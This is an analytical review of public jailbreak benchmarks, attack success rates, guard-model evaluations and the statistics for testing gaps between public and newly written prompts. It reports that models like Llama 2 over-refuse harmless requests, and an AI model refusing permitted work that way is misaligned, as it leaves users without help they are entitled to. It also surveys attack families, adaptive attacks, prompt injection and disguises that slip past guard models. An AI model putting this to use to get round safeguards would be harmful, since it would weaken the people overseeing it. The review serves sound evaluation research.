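# Do Attack Success Rates on Public Jailbreak Benchmarks Hold for New Kinds of Attack?

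## Jailbreak benchmarks, attack success rates and attack families

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with violent crime, weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. Since 2023 researchers have published sets of harmful requests, called public benchmarks, that anyone can use to measure how often a model complies. The usual measure is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, for which a judge decides that the model gave the harmful response.

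A low attack success rate means that the model resisted most of the prompts in the test. Readers usually want to know how the model would fare against prompts and tricks that nobody has tried on it yet. Whether the rate is a fair guide to that depends on what the test contained, which varies a good deal between benchmarks.

### How a test runs

A test begins with a seed prompt, which is a harmful request in plain words. The tester can send it unchanged, as a direct request, or first apply an attack, which disguises or transforms the request but keeps its aim, for example by setting it inside a role-play or writing it in code. A judge then decides whether the model's answer counts as a success for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or a second language model.

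Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, give the rate as a formula. Take a harmful behaviour y, an attack method that turns it into N test prompts x₁ to x_N, and a model f. Then

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt i, and c is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If 12 of 200 prompts draw out the harmful answer, the attack success rate is 6%.

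The formula doesn't specify which attack the tester uses or how strict the judge is. Some studies also count harmful goals instead of prompts, and count a success if any one of several attempts works. The rate therefore describes the whole set-up, not just the model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that changing the judge or the number of attempts can change how the attacks rank.

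### Four public benchmarks

AdvBench is the oldest of the four benchmarks that recur in this literature. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built it to test their own attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It contains 500 harmful strings, which the attacker tries to make the model reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful instructions, for which an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. The instructions are direct requests, and some are near-duplicates of each other. When 388 of them were sent to commercial models in 2023 without any attack, GPT-4 complied with 8.0%, GPT-3.5 with 1.8%, and Claude 1, Claude 2 and PaLM-2 with none. A new model with a near-zero rate on plain AdvBench prompts has therefore only matched the chatbots of 2023.

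HarmBench is larger and more varied. Its 510 behaviours consist of 200 standard requests in the style of AdvBench, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of background material and 110 that come with an image. A fine-tuned language model judges most answers. It counts a clear attempt as a success even if the code in the answer would not run, because Mazeika and colleagues wanted to measure whether a model complies separately from how well it does the task. For copyrighted text they used a stricter check that looks for the protected words themselves. The behaviours are again plain requests, and the attacks come from 18 separate methods. One of these, "Direct Request", sends the behaviour unaltered. A "HarmBench score" can therefore mean a rate on plain requests or a rate under heavy attack, and a reader has to check which.

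*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) contains 100 harmful requests in ten categories drawn from OpenAI's usage policies. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic, so that testers can check whether a model refuses too much. An open language model, Llama 3 70B, judges whether each answer is a jailbreak. Unlike AdvBench, JailbreakBench also includes a growing archive of finished attack prompts that worked on particular models. The archive matters for novelty because developers may train on it, as Chao and colleagues hope they will.

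StrongREJECT, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 direct requests in six categories. Souly and colleagues kept only requests that the main commercial models refused and that have a checkable answer. Where the other benchmarks mostly mark answers as success or failure, StrongREJECT grades them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

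"Refused" is 1 or 0. A language model rates how convincing and how specific the answer is from 1 to 5, and these ratings are rescaled to between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0 whatever else it contains. An answer that is fully convincing but only half specific scores 0.75. A rambling answer that doesn't refuse scores close to 0, although a judge that only checks for refusal phrases would count it as a success. Souly and colleagues used the benchmark to compare 37 attacks.

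These four sets overlap. Of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it. About a tenth of StrongREJECT also comes from AdvBench. A developer who reports low attack success rates on all four has therefore run fewer than four independent tests.

### Attack families and degrees of novelty

An attack family is a group of attacks that work by the same mechanism, and models resist some families much better than others. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) for MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. On average, attacks built on role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format drew them 32.8% of the time. Encodings, small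 changes to the text and blunt instructions to ignore the rules each drew them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

An overall attack success rate averages over whichever attack families the tester included, and the mix can be lopsided. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a red-teaming challenge, in which people try to break models, and finds that 51.0% of the hostile dialogues relied on impersonation or a fictional scenario. An overall rate from that challenge would mostly reflect how models respond to those two tactics.

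Researchers disagree about how to divide attacks into families. Maple and colleagues use a taxonomy of four broad families, eight categories and seventeen specific mechanisms, and assign each attack to exactly one mechanism. *Guarding the Guardrails* has seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) sorts attacks by the training weakness they exploit, such as safety training that never covered a certain form of input, or a conflict between being helpful and being safe. For attacks on agents, which are models that use tools over many steps, *BLINDSPOT* (2026) describes 22 families along six dimensions, arguing that a single mechanism label per family would lose too much information.

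Whether an attack counts as new depends on the taxonomy. If a developer trains a model to resist impersonation and then tests it on persuasion, the test uses a new family under the seven-family scheme. It might not under a scheme based on training weaknesses, because both attacks may well exploit the same conflict between helpfulness and safety. A claim that a model withstands "new kinds of attack" therefore has to specify a taxonomy before anyone can check it.

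A test can also be new in several ways. The mildest is new wording of a known request, where the benchmark already covers the harm and only the sentence differs. Partly to address this, HarmBench reserves 410 of its behaviours for testing and forbids developers to tune on them or on anything with the same meaning. Because the behaviours are published, the rule relies on developers to follow it voluntarily.

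New harmful content is a bigger change, because the request concerns a harm that the familiar prompts do not include. A known attack may still work on such a request. Zou and colleagues optimised a single attack string on 25 AdvBench instructions and then attached it to 100 others. Its success rate against Llama 2 was 88% on the first group and 84% on the second. The change of content made little difference for that attack, which is a reason to record how new the request is separately from how new the attack is.

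A new attack family uses a different method to make the same request. In an early experiment of this kind, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against one attack, which searches for a string of characters to add to the request. That attack's success rate fell to 5.9%, compared with 30.2% against Llama 2 13B, the next most robust model. The training also helped against every other attack, but less against dissimilar ones, including two in which a second language model rewrites the request over several rounds. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several diverse attacks for the protection to generalise.

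The hardest case is an adaptive attacker, who revises the attack after seeing how the target responds. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks against 12 published defences. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The same pattern appears with prompt injection, where the hostile text is in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low attack success rates against fixed attack strings had rates of up to 50.0% against adaptive ones.

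An adaptive attacker doesn't need to invent a new family of attacks. Nasr and colleagues stress that they used existing ideas, which they tuned carefully and ran with ample computing power. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) reflects this by giving every attack two independent labels, one for how it disguises the harmful intent and one for how it searches for a prompt that works. With a long enough search, an old disguise can succeed even against a model that has been exposed to it many times.

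### Three gaps that share a name

Reports that a model "does much worse" on a harder test can refer to three different comparisons.

One measure compares responses to plain prompts with responses to attacked prompts. MLCommons's version, the resilience gap, is the share of safe responses to plain seed prompts minus the share of safe responses to the same seeds under attack. Maple and colleagues tested their eight models on 264 seeds, with and without attacks. The unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. For an earlier version of the benchmark, MLCommons reported that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on plain prompts.

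Another compares public prompts with private ones that the developer has never seen, often called held-out prompts. The harms and attacks should be alike in both sets, so that the main difference is exposure. The last compares known attack families with unseen ones, and the harmful requests should stay fixed. Both are generalisation gaps, because they measure whether a score carries over from the familiar to the unfamiliar. The resilience gap does not measure this. Maple and colleagues took their seeds from a public practice set and their attacks from published research and community reports. They keep the finished attack prompts secret, but they have no matching public set to compare them with. Their resilience gap of 7.57 points therefore measures how much known attacks weaken the models, not how much unknown attacks would.

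The invented attack success rates below show how the gaps can come apart.

| Model | Public prompts, sent plainly | Public prompts, known attacks | Private prompts, known attacks | Public prompts, unseen family | Plain-to-attacked gap | Public-to-private gap | Known-to-unseen gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 38 points | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2% | 5% | 35% | 5% | 3 points | 30 points | 0 |
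| C | 2% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 3 points | 0 | 40 points |
| D | 20% | 8% | 8% | 8% | −12 points | 0 | 0 |

Model A is weak against all kinds of attack, and its public score reflects this. Model B resists the published prompts but fails on new ones, as one would expect if its developer had trained on the benchmark. Model C has learned to resist particular kinds of attack. A tester using only the public prompts and known attacks would find the same 5% attack success rate for B and C and rank both far above A, yet C does worse than A against an unseen attack family. Model D gives fewer harmful answers under attack than when asked directly, which is plausible because Maple and colleagues found negative gaps in three of their eight models.

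Studies often change more than one thing at a time. If a team writes new private prompts and also disguises them with a new family of attack, the size of the resulting gap alone cannot show how much each change contributed. It is also hard for outsiders to establish that an attack is unseen. Researchers who train their own filter know which attacks they left out, but those who test a commercial model are usually guessing about its training data.

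### Why refusing can look like safety

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a jailbreak benchmark made up only of harmful requests. As Maple and colleagues put it, "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe". Benchmarks of ability don't reward such uniform behaviour, because a model that gives the same reply to every mathematics problem will fail nearly all of them.

No developer sells a model like that, but milder versions are plausible. A model may refuse because of a surface cue, such as a word or phrase that sounds harmful regardless of what the request means. If public benchmarks are full of the same alarming phrases, a model that has learned those phrases will score as well on all of them as a model that recognises harmful aims. The cue can also be in the attack itself. Maple and colleagues suggest that some developers may train systems to detect signs of a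 jailbreak and reject the prompt even when the underlying request is harmless. They offer this as one possible reason for the negative gaps, along with real robustness, judging errors and failure to understand the disguised request, but they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data.

The harmless twins in JailbreakBench give a rough check on whether a model refuses too much. Chao and colleagues found that Llama 2 refused more than 60% of them, while Vicuna, another open model, refused 9%. Some of the twins are borderline, so a few refusals are defensible, but at 60% Llama 2 seems to react to the topic more than to the request. Llama 2 also had low attack success rates on three of the four attacks they tried (0%, 3% and 0%), each as low as or lower than the other three models' rates. The fourth attack, which combined a hand-tuned template with a random search for text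 to add, succeeded 90% of the time against Llama 2 and 78% against GPT-4.

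## Studies that compare public prompts with newly written ones

If a model resists a public benchmark partly because its training included the prompts, the attack success rate should be higher on new prompts. Since late 2025, several researchers have tested this by writing or collecting unpublished prompts and running them alongside public ones. In the two studies that emphasize this comparison most, every model listed did 6 to 83 percentage points worse on the new prompts. It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from novelty, because most of the new prompts were of a different kind from the public ones.

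### Chat models on AdvBench and on private robot scenarios

Wedd's 2026 preprint, *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, reports the largest gap. Wedd wrote 60 scenarios in March 2026 and kept them in a private repository, so models released before then cannot have trained on them. The scenarios all involve robots or other machines and form six families of ten. In one family, each step of a task is harmless but the steps together cause harm. In another, technical vocabulary makes a harmful act sound routine. The other four use mounting urgency, a reward signal that favours a dangerous action, false sensor readings, and a task divided among several agents.

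For the public prompts, Wedd used the first 60 requests in AdvBench. Wedd judged responses with a keyword search for refusal phrases, and ran both tests on Alibaba's Qwen3-8b, the main subject, and two comparison models, Arcee's Trinity Large Preview and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-nano.

| Model | AdvBench | New scenarios | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8b | 15.3% (9 of 59) | 98.3% (59 of 60) | 83 points |
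| Trinity Large Preview | 36.7% (11 of 30) | 88.1% (52 of 59) | 51 points |
| Nemotron-3-nano | 43.3% (13 of 30) | 76.7% (46 of 60) | 33 points |

Wedd expected some gap because the new scenarios are harder to refuse than AdvBench's blunt requests, and treats Nemotron's 33-point gap as the size of that effect. Qwen3-8b's gap is 50 points larger. Wedd attributes the difference to contamination, arguing that the model memorized what AdvBench prompts look like instead of learning to recognize harm. AdvBench has been public since 2023, and some open safety-training sets pair its prompts with refusals, so Qwen3-8b may have learned to refuse those requests and little else. Wedd also points out that Qwen3-8b refused only once across all six families, as if it had no trained refusal for such prompts.

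The excess is 50 points with Nemotron as the baseline but 32 with Trinity. Wedd calls Qwen3-8b's gap 2.7 times Nemotron's, which is a ratio of effect sizes. In percentage points, the gap is 2.5 times Nemotron's and 1.6 times Trinity's. There is also no independent evidence that either comparison model is free of contamination. If Nemotron had been trained on AdvBench, its 33-point gap would already include some of the effect that Wedd wants to isolate.

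Subtracting a baseline also assumes that the new scenarios are equally hard for every model. That is doubtful for the family in which harmless steps add up to harm, because a model has to foresee a physical consequence before it can refuse, and a small model may be unable to. Failure-First, the research project behind the preprint, ran early versions of three of the families on two other models and noticed that they complied more readily when spotting the hazard took several steps of reasoning. They complied in 6 of 8 cases in the harmless-steps family, against 3 of 9 for relabelled acts and 2 of 6 for mounting pressure. When a language model regraded the responses, the counts became 5 of 8, 5 of 9 and 4 of 6, according to Failure-First's *Six New Attack Families*. Most of these were partial compliance, where the model voiced a concern and carried on. There are too few cases to rank the families,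 but the two models did refuse some of the scenarios.

Other results from the project suggest that Qwen3-8b was weak against attacks in general. Failure-First's *Did Qwen3 Fix AI Safety?* reports an attack success rate of 65.1% for the model over 344 tests from the project's wider collection, which includes role-play, gradual escalation over several turns and other well-known attack types. The test conditions differ, so the two rates are not strictly comparable. Even so, a model that fails against familiar attacks about two-thirds of the time would show a large gap between plain AdvBench requests and almost any attack, published or not.

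Some of the numbers also need checking. Trinity's rate on the new families is 88.1% in one of Wedd's tables and 56.7% in another, and they can't both be right for the same test. With the lower figure, Trinity's gap falls from 51 points to 20. Wedd uses the higher figure to show that the gap recurs in a second model, and the lower one to show that the new scenarios are not trivially easy for attackers. Failure-First has also had to correct a different Qwen3 result. It had reported near-zero rates for several newer Qwen3 models that it reached through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, but later found that 75 of 77 responses were error messages. Wedd tested Qwen3-8b through the same service, which is a reason to check the raw responses but doesn't show a fault in the preprint.

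Wedd also compares Qwen3-8b with the much larger Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters). Qwen3.5 complied with 46.4% of the new scenarios it received, or 7.1% if its 11 empty responses count as refusals. Wedd treats the contrast with Qwen3-8b's 98.3% as further evidence of contamination, reasoning that the larger model had better safety training and the smaller one had mostly learned the benchmark. But Qwen3.5 received only 28 of the 60 scenarios, which Wedd picked because another model, Gemma3, had complied with all of them. This selection guarantees Gemma3's 100% rate on the set, and the other models' rates are not estimates for the full 60. Wedd also did not run the AdvBench test on Qwen3.5 or the other large model in this part of the study, Nemotron 3 Super, so neither model's public-to-private gap can be calculated.

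Wedd acknowledges many of these limits, including the keyword judge, the small samples, the missing AdvBench runs and the use of only one public benchmark. A later report, *The State of Adversarial AI Safety 2026* (Wedd, 2026), nevertheless states the conclusion more broadly. It lists "Published safety benchmarks are contaminated" as a headline finding and supports it with the same result for Qwen3-8b on AdvBench.

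### Guard models on public and new prompts

Developers often put a guard model, a separate classifier that screens for harm, in front of the chat model. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. Of these, 1,300 came from public sources, namely JailbreakBench, two collections of known jailbreaks and a set of harmless conversations. The other 145 were new, and most of them set a request in a professional context, with 47 framed as research and 28 as corporate business. The rest included social engineering, attempts to override the model's instructions, and borderline questions.

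Young measured accuracy, the share of prompts that a guard model correctly blocked or allowed. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that training on public benchmarks may explain the larger drops, but also names differences in the type of prompt as a possible cause. Young recommends judging guard models mainly by how well they generalise.

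The accuracy figures are hard to compare because the public and new sets contain very different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, against ten of the 145 new ones. A guard model that never blocks anything would therefore be right on about 38.5% of the public prompts and 6.9% of the new ones. The gap of almost 32 points would make it appear to generalise badly, although it treats every prompt the same.

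Young also published each model's accuracy on harmless prompts overall, so it is possible to estimate the gap for harmful prompts alone. Let P be accuracy on the public part, N accuracy on the new part, and b accuracy on harmless prompts, and assume that b is the same in both parts. Then

harmful public prompts caught = (1300 × P − 500 × b) / 800

harmful new prompts caught = (145 × N − 10 × b) / 135

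For LlamaGuard-3-8B, P is 51.1%, N is 24.8% and b is 97.3%. According to the formulas, the model catches 22% of harmful prompts in the public part and 19% in the new part, a gap of 3 points compared with the published 26. The last three columns below show this recalculation, which Young did not publish.

| Guard model | Published gap in accuracy | Harmful public prompts caught (estimate) | Harmful new prompts caught (estimate) | Gap on harmful prompts (estimate) |
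|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 91% | 30% | 61 points |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 points | 84% | 38% | 46 points |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 points | 83% | 44% | 39 points |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 40.6 points | 49% | 19% | 30 points |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 38.6 points | 49% | 23% | 26 points |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 points | 59% | 50% | 9 points |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 points | 34% | 25% | 9 points |
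| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 22% | 19% | 3 points |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 50% | 49% | 2 points |

The counts in these formulas are partly inferred because Young's list of sources is inconsistent. It contains 610 harmless prompts, but its total row gives 510, so the sources add up to 1,545 prompts instead of 1,445. The results by category add up correctly and imply 800 harmful public prompts, 135 harmful new ones and 510 harmless ones. With those counts, the estimates match Young's published accuracy on all harmful prompts to within about half a point for every model in the table.

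The assumption about harmless prompts makes little difference, because the new part has only ten of them. Qwen3Guard's gap on harmful prompts would be between 53 and 62 points however many of the ten it got right, and LlamaGuard-3-8B's would be between −6 and 3.

The recalculation removes most of the apparent gap for some models and none of it for others. Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught more than four fifths of the harmful public prompts but fewer than half of the harmful new ones. Most of the models with small gaps already did poorly on the public prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, missed nearly four in five of the harmful ones.

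For the same reason, a small gap is a poor guide to which guard model to use. Young suggests that Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B may suit places where new attacks are likely, and it caught more of the harmful new prompts than Qwen3Guard. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts, public or new, and wrongly blocked a third of the harmless ones. A guard model that flagged prompts at random half the time would catch about half of each set and have no gap. In 11.1% of cases, Granite-Guardian also answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of classifying it.

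### What changes along with novelty

The fall in Qwen3Guard's detection is too large for the mixture of prompts to explain. But Young's new prompts are also harder to recognise as harmful, and some examples in the paper hardly seem harmful at all. One asks for ordinary safety advice about which household chemicals people should never mix. Another asks how an organisation would detect and limit a disinformation campaign. In a third, a customer wants a late refund after a death in the family.

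Young apparently expected guard models to block such prompts. In the borderline category, which includes the question about chemicals, the models were wrong 88.9% of the time, and nearly all of those errors count as harmful prompts let through. Young reports that the people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely, which shows that they applied a standard consistently, but the guard models may have been trained to a different one. There is no obvious reason why a classifier trained to detect violence, crime and sexual content should block a request for a refund. Letting it through may reflect a difference between the classifier's rules and the labellers', rather than a failure to recognise an unfamiliar attack.

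Difficulty also varies a great deal among the public prompts. Across the models, error rates on the harmful JailbreakBench categories ranged from 8.9% to 27.8%, while the error rate on jailbreaks that users had posted online in 2022 and 2023 was 56.9%. Both sets were public well before Young's test, so a change in the kind of prompt can produce a gap of at least 29 points, as large as several of those in the table, even when all the prompts are public.

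Another of Young's results doesn't fit easily with memorisation. When Young changed the guard models' classification instructions, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only 1.0 point, compared with 20.7 points for ShieldGemma-2B. Young takes this stability as a sign of "true semantic understanding". But nine tenths of the prompts in that test were public, so it shows that Qwen3Guard handles unfamiliar instructions but gives little evidence of how it handles unfamiliar attacks.

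Wedd's comparison has the same problem to a greater degree. The AdvBench requests are short, concern general crime and abuse, and state the harm openly, while the new scenarios are longer, concern machines, and mostly leave the harm implicit. Wedd finds topic and length each partly plausible as rival explanations, but argues that neither accounts for the difference between Qwen3-8b and Nemotron, since the change in prompts was the same for both models. That argument holds only if the change affects both models equally. A model with 8 billion parameters may well contain less information about industrial hazards than one with 30 billion, or have had less safety training on them.

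Wedd compared public requests in plain words with new, disguised ones, so the results cannot separate the effect of novelty from the effect of disguise. Qwen3-8b complied with 15% of the first group and 98% of the second, but Wedd did not test new plain requests or public disguised ones. If Qwen3-8b had complied with 20% of new plain requests, novelty would account for 5 points of the 83-point gap and disguise for 78. If it had complied with 90%, novelty would account for 75 points and disguise for 8.

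Wedd recognises this and proposes new prompts in the same direct format as AdvBench but with different harmful content. These would still differ in topic, so ideally the topics would be matched too. An equivalent test for Young's study would use new prompts that differ from JailbreakBench requests or older jailbreaks only in wording, with labels that follow each guard model's own definition of harm.

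### Guard models on live traffic

A larger comparison, *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), separates new disguises from new harms, which Wedd and Young combine. The team collected prompts from the live traffic of Sangfor, a security company that employs some of its members, and built test sets for six threats that Sangfor's own guard model had let through. Three of the threats disguise familiar harms in new ways, using classical Chinese, role-play, and mathematical notation. The other three are harms that the guard model had not learned about, expressed in ordinary language: false claims about which country a place belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling. The team ran publicly available guard models on these sets and on six public benchmarks.

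They report F1 scores, which penalise both missed harm and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the percentage of harmful prompts that the guard model flags, and precision is the percentage of the prompts it flags that are harmful. The table gives simple averages of the published scores for four of the guard models.

| Guard model | Six public benchmarks | Three new disguises | Three new kinds of harm |
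|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.6 | 85.8 | 46.6 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 88.4 | 84.6 | 61.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 73.2 | 60.0 | 32.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 70.2 | 39.8 | 24.2 |

Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the largest gap in Young's test, did as well on the new disguises as on the public benchmarks, but it did poorly on the new kinds of harm. Its result on the disguises suggests that it recognises more than the wording of public prompts, although the two studies use different measures and languages. LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma did worse on both, which Ming and colleagues attribute partly to language, because both models were built around English and much of the traffic is Chinese.

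The scores also depend on how harm is defined. No publicly available guard model scored above 27.1 on the false territorial claims. Sangfor's categories follow the content rules of the jurisdiction where its product operates, and a guard model from elsewhere may have no rule against saying that a city belongs to the wrong country. YuFeng-XGuard-8B averages 86.5 on the other two new harms, close to its score on the public benchmarks.

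Ming and colleagues started from threats that Sangfor's guard model had missed, much as Wedd chose 28 scenarios that had all worked on Gemma3. Ming and colleagues argue that other guard models' low scores confirm "real blind spots" and don't result from this selection. But guard models with similar training are likely to miss the same things, and new threats that Sangfor's model caught never entered the test. The scores therefore measure how guard models do on selected hard cases, not on new prompts in general.

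An unfamiliar style can also make a guard model block too many harmless prompts. Sangfor's original guard model caught 97.4% of the harmful role-play prompts but also blocked 66.9% of the harmless ones.

The same data allow a more closely matched comparison of public and private prompts. For each disguise, Ming and colleagues made a second set using a published attack method based on the same technique. If public attacks were generally easier for guard models to recognise, scores should be higher on these second sets than on the live traffic. For mathematical notation, all eight publicly available guard models scored higher on the published method, but for classical Chinese, seven of the eight scored lower. The guard models therefore did not score consistently higher on published attacks, although the sets differ in more than their origin.

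### When the private set is the easier one

Private prompts can be easier for detectors than public ones. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) tested several detectors on 50 private prompts and on the 200 requests in JailbreakBench. One detector, protectai-v2, had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on the private prompts and 0.000 on JailbreakBench. Neves and colleagues treat JailbreakBench as the unseen test and interpret the drop as evidence of memorisation. They acknowledge that the language model that wrote the private prompts may have reproduced attack patterns that were already public.

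The two sets again differ in content. The private set has jailbreaks and injected instructions, which look like attacks, while JailbreakBench has plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless. On JailbreakBench, protectai-v2 flagged none of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. One would expect this from a detector that detects signs of manipulation, since plain requests contain none. Memorisation may have contributed to its perfect score on the private set, but it isn't needed to explain the drop on JailbreakBench.

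GuardNet, the detector that Neves and colleagues built, had an F1 score of 0.92 on the private set and 0.714 on JailbreakBench. They had raised the first score from 0.77 by adjusting the detector's threshold, and they caution that tuning a threshold on the final test set inflates results. The second score is only slightly better than the 0.667 that a detector would get by flagging every prompt in a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts (a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5). GuardNet also flagged 53% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench.

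### Drawing public and private prompts from one pool

Test prompts can be new to developers without differing in kind from prompts they have already seen. *AILuminate* (2025) describes a safety benchmark from MLCommons, which hired suppliers to write a large pool of prompts. MLCommons then drew two sets of 12,000 at random from that pool, each with 1,000 prompts for every category of harm. Developers can request the practice set to test their models, while MLCommons keeps the official set confidential and uses it for grading.

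The prompts are split at random between the practice and official sets, so the two should be alike in topic, length, disguise and labelling. If a developer trains on the practice set and the model then does clearly better on it than on the official set, exposure to the practice prompts is the natural explanation. The sets are large enough that, at an unsafe-response rate of around 10%, a difference of one percentage point between them would be more than chance usually produces. MLCommons also holds further prompts in reserve, which it can rotate into the official set to check for overfitting.

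This design answers a narrower question than the one Wedd and Young ask. The AILuminate prompts are mostly ordinary requests, some with a misleading context, so comparing the two sets would show whether exposure had inflated a score on that kind of prompt. A model could do equally well on both sets and still be vulnerable to a new attack family. A gap might also be small because few developers had trained on the practice set, only a tenth of which is openly available.

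MLCommons could extend the method to jailbreaks. It already makes jailbreak tests by applying known attacks to ordinary safety prompts, as Maple and colleagues describe. Applying the same attacks to safety prompts from both sets would measure the effect of familiar requests. To measure the effect of familiar attacks, MLCommons could also publish a random half of the finished attack prompts, keep the other half secret, and compare later models' scores on the two halves.

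## Testing a gap for significance and measuring its size

With only sixty prompts in each set, some gap between public and new prompts would appear by chance even if a model were equally vulnerable to both. Wedd published the counts for Qwen3-8b, so anyone can calculate how much of its gap chance could explain and how strong the evidence is that the gap is larger than those of other models.

| Prompts | Complied | Refused | Total |
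|---|---|---|---|
| New scenarios | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| AdvBench | 9 | 50 | 59 |
| Total | 68 | 51 | 119 |

The two rates differ by 59/60 − 9/59 = 0.831, or 83.1 percentage points. The tests and measures below use the four counts of compliance and refusal and assume that the judge's verdicts are correct.

### Error bars for a rate and for a gap

The 83.1 points describe these 119 responses. Readers usually want to know the rate for all prompts of the same kind, and a confidence interval gives a plausible range for it. If researchers repeated a study many times, 95% of their 95% intervals should contain the true rate.

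The textbook interval for a rate p from n prompts is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this approach, which works well for benchmarks with thousands of questions but fails on small tests with rates near 0% or 100%. For the new scenarios, it gives an interval of 95.1% to 101.6%, but a rate can't exceed 100%. Qwen3-8b complied with all ten scenarios in five of the six families, and for each of those families the interval has zero width, even though ten prompts are too few to determine the rate exactly.

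The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With z = 1.96, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The extra terms pull the middle of the range towards 50% and keep the range between 0% and 100%. With this method, Wedd gets ranges of 91.1% to 99.7% for the new scenarios and 8.2% to 26.5% for AdvBench. For a family with ten successes out of ten, the range is 72.2% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared methods for computing confidence intervals on simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions where they knew the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian one stayed close to their target coverage at every test size.

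The gap needs an interval of its own. Its standard error, which measures how much it would typically vary between repetitions, is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

This comes to 5.0 points, which gives an interval of 73 to 93 points. Newcombe's method, which combines the two Wilson intervals, gives 70 to 90 points and is safer when one rate is this close to 100%.

Nguyen and colleagues provide an independent check on the lower of the two rates. They sent Qwen3-8B 50 AdvBench requests, with no near-duplicates, and keyword matching counted 8% of the responses as compliant. The Wilson interval is 3% to 19%, which overlaps with Wedd's. If 8% is closer to the true rate, the gap is about 90 points.

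### Whether chance could explain the gap

The chi-square test starts from the assumption that the model complies equally often with both kinds of prompt. Since it complied with 68 of 119 prompts overall, one would then expect about 34.3 successes among the 60 new scenarios and 33.7 among the 59 AdvBench requests. The test adds up how far each of the four observed counts, O, lies from its expected count, E:

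χ² = Σ (|O − E| − 0.5)² / E

The 0.5 is Yates's correction, which is needed because counts are whole numbers while the chi-square distribution is continuous. The result is 80.5 (83.8 without the correction). If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The p-value for 80.5 is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. People often mistake it for the probability that chance produced the result. It is also a poor measure of a gap's size, because a gap of two percentage points can have a tiny p-value if the test contains enough prompts.

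Fisher's exact test keeps the row and column totals fixed and adds up the probabilities of all tables no more likely than the observed one, so it doesn't need the chi-square approximation. By convention, it is the better choice when any expected count is below about 5. The smallest here is 25.3, so either test will do. Wedd reports a Fisher p-value of 5 × 10⁻²³, thousands of times smaller than the chi-square one, but under either test a gap this large would be extremely unlikely to arise by chance alone.

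The choice of test matters more for the early trials by Failure-First, in which two models complied in 6 of 8 cases in the harmless-steps family and 2 of 6 under mounting pressure. A chi-square test gives p = 0.12 without correction and 0.31 with Yates's correction, while Fisher's test gives 0.28. None of these results is significant, but the uncorrected test makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

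Fisher's test errs in the other direction. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on it are too wide for small samples, and they prefer a Bayesian calculation. If we start by assuming that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the results of 6 of 8 and 2 of 6 imply a 93% probability that the harmless-steps family has the higher rate. That is a reason to run more trials, but not enough to conclude that the rates differ.

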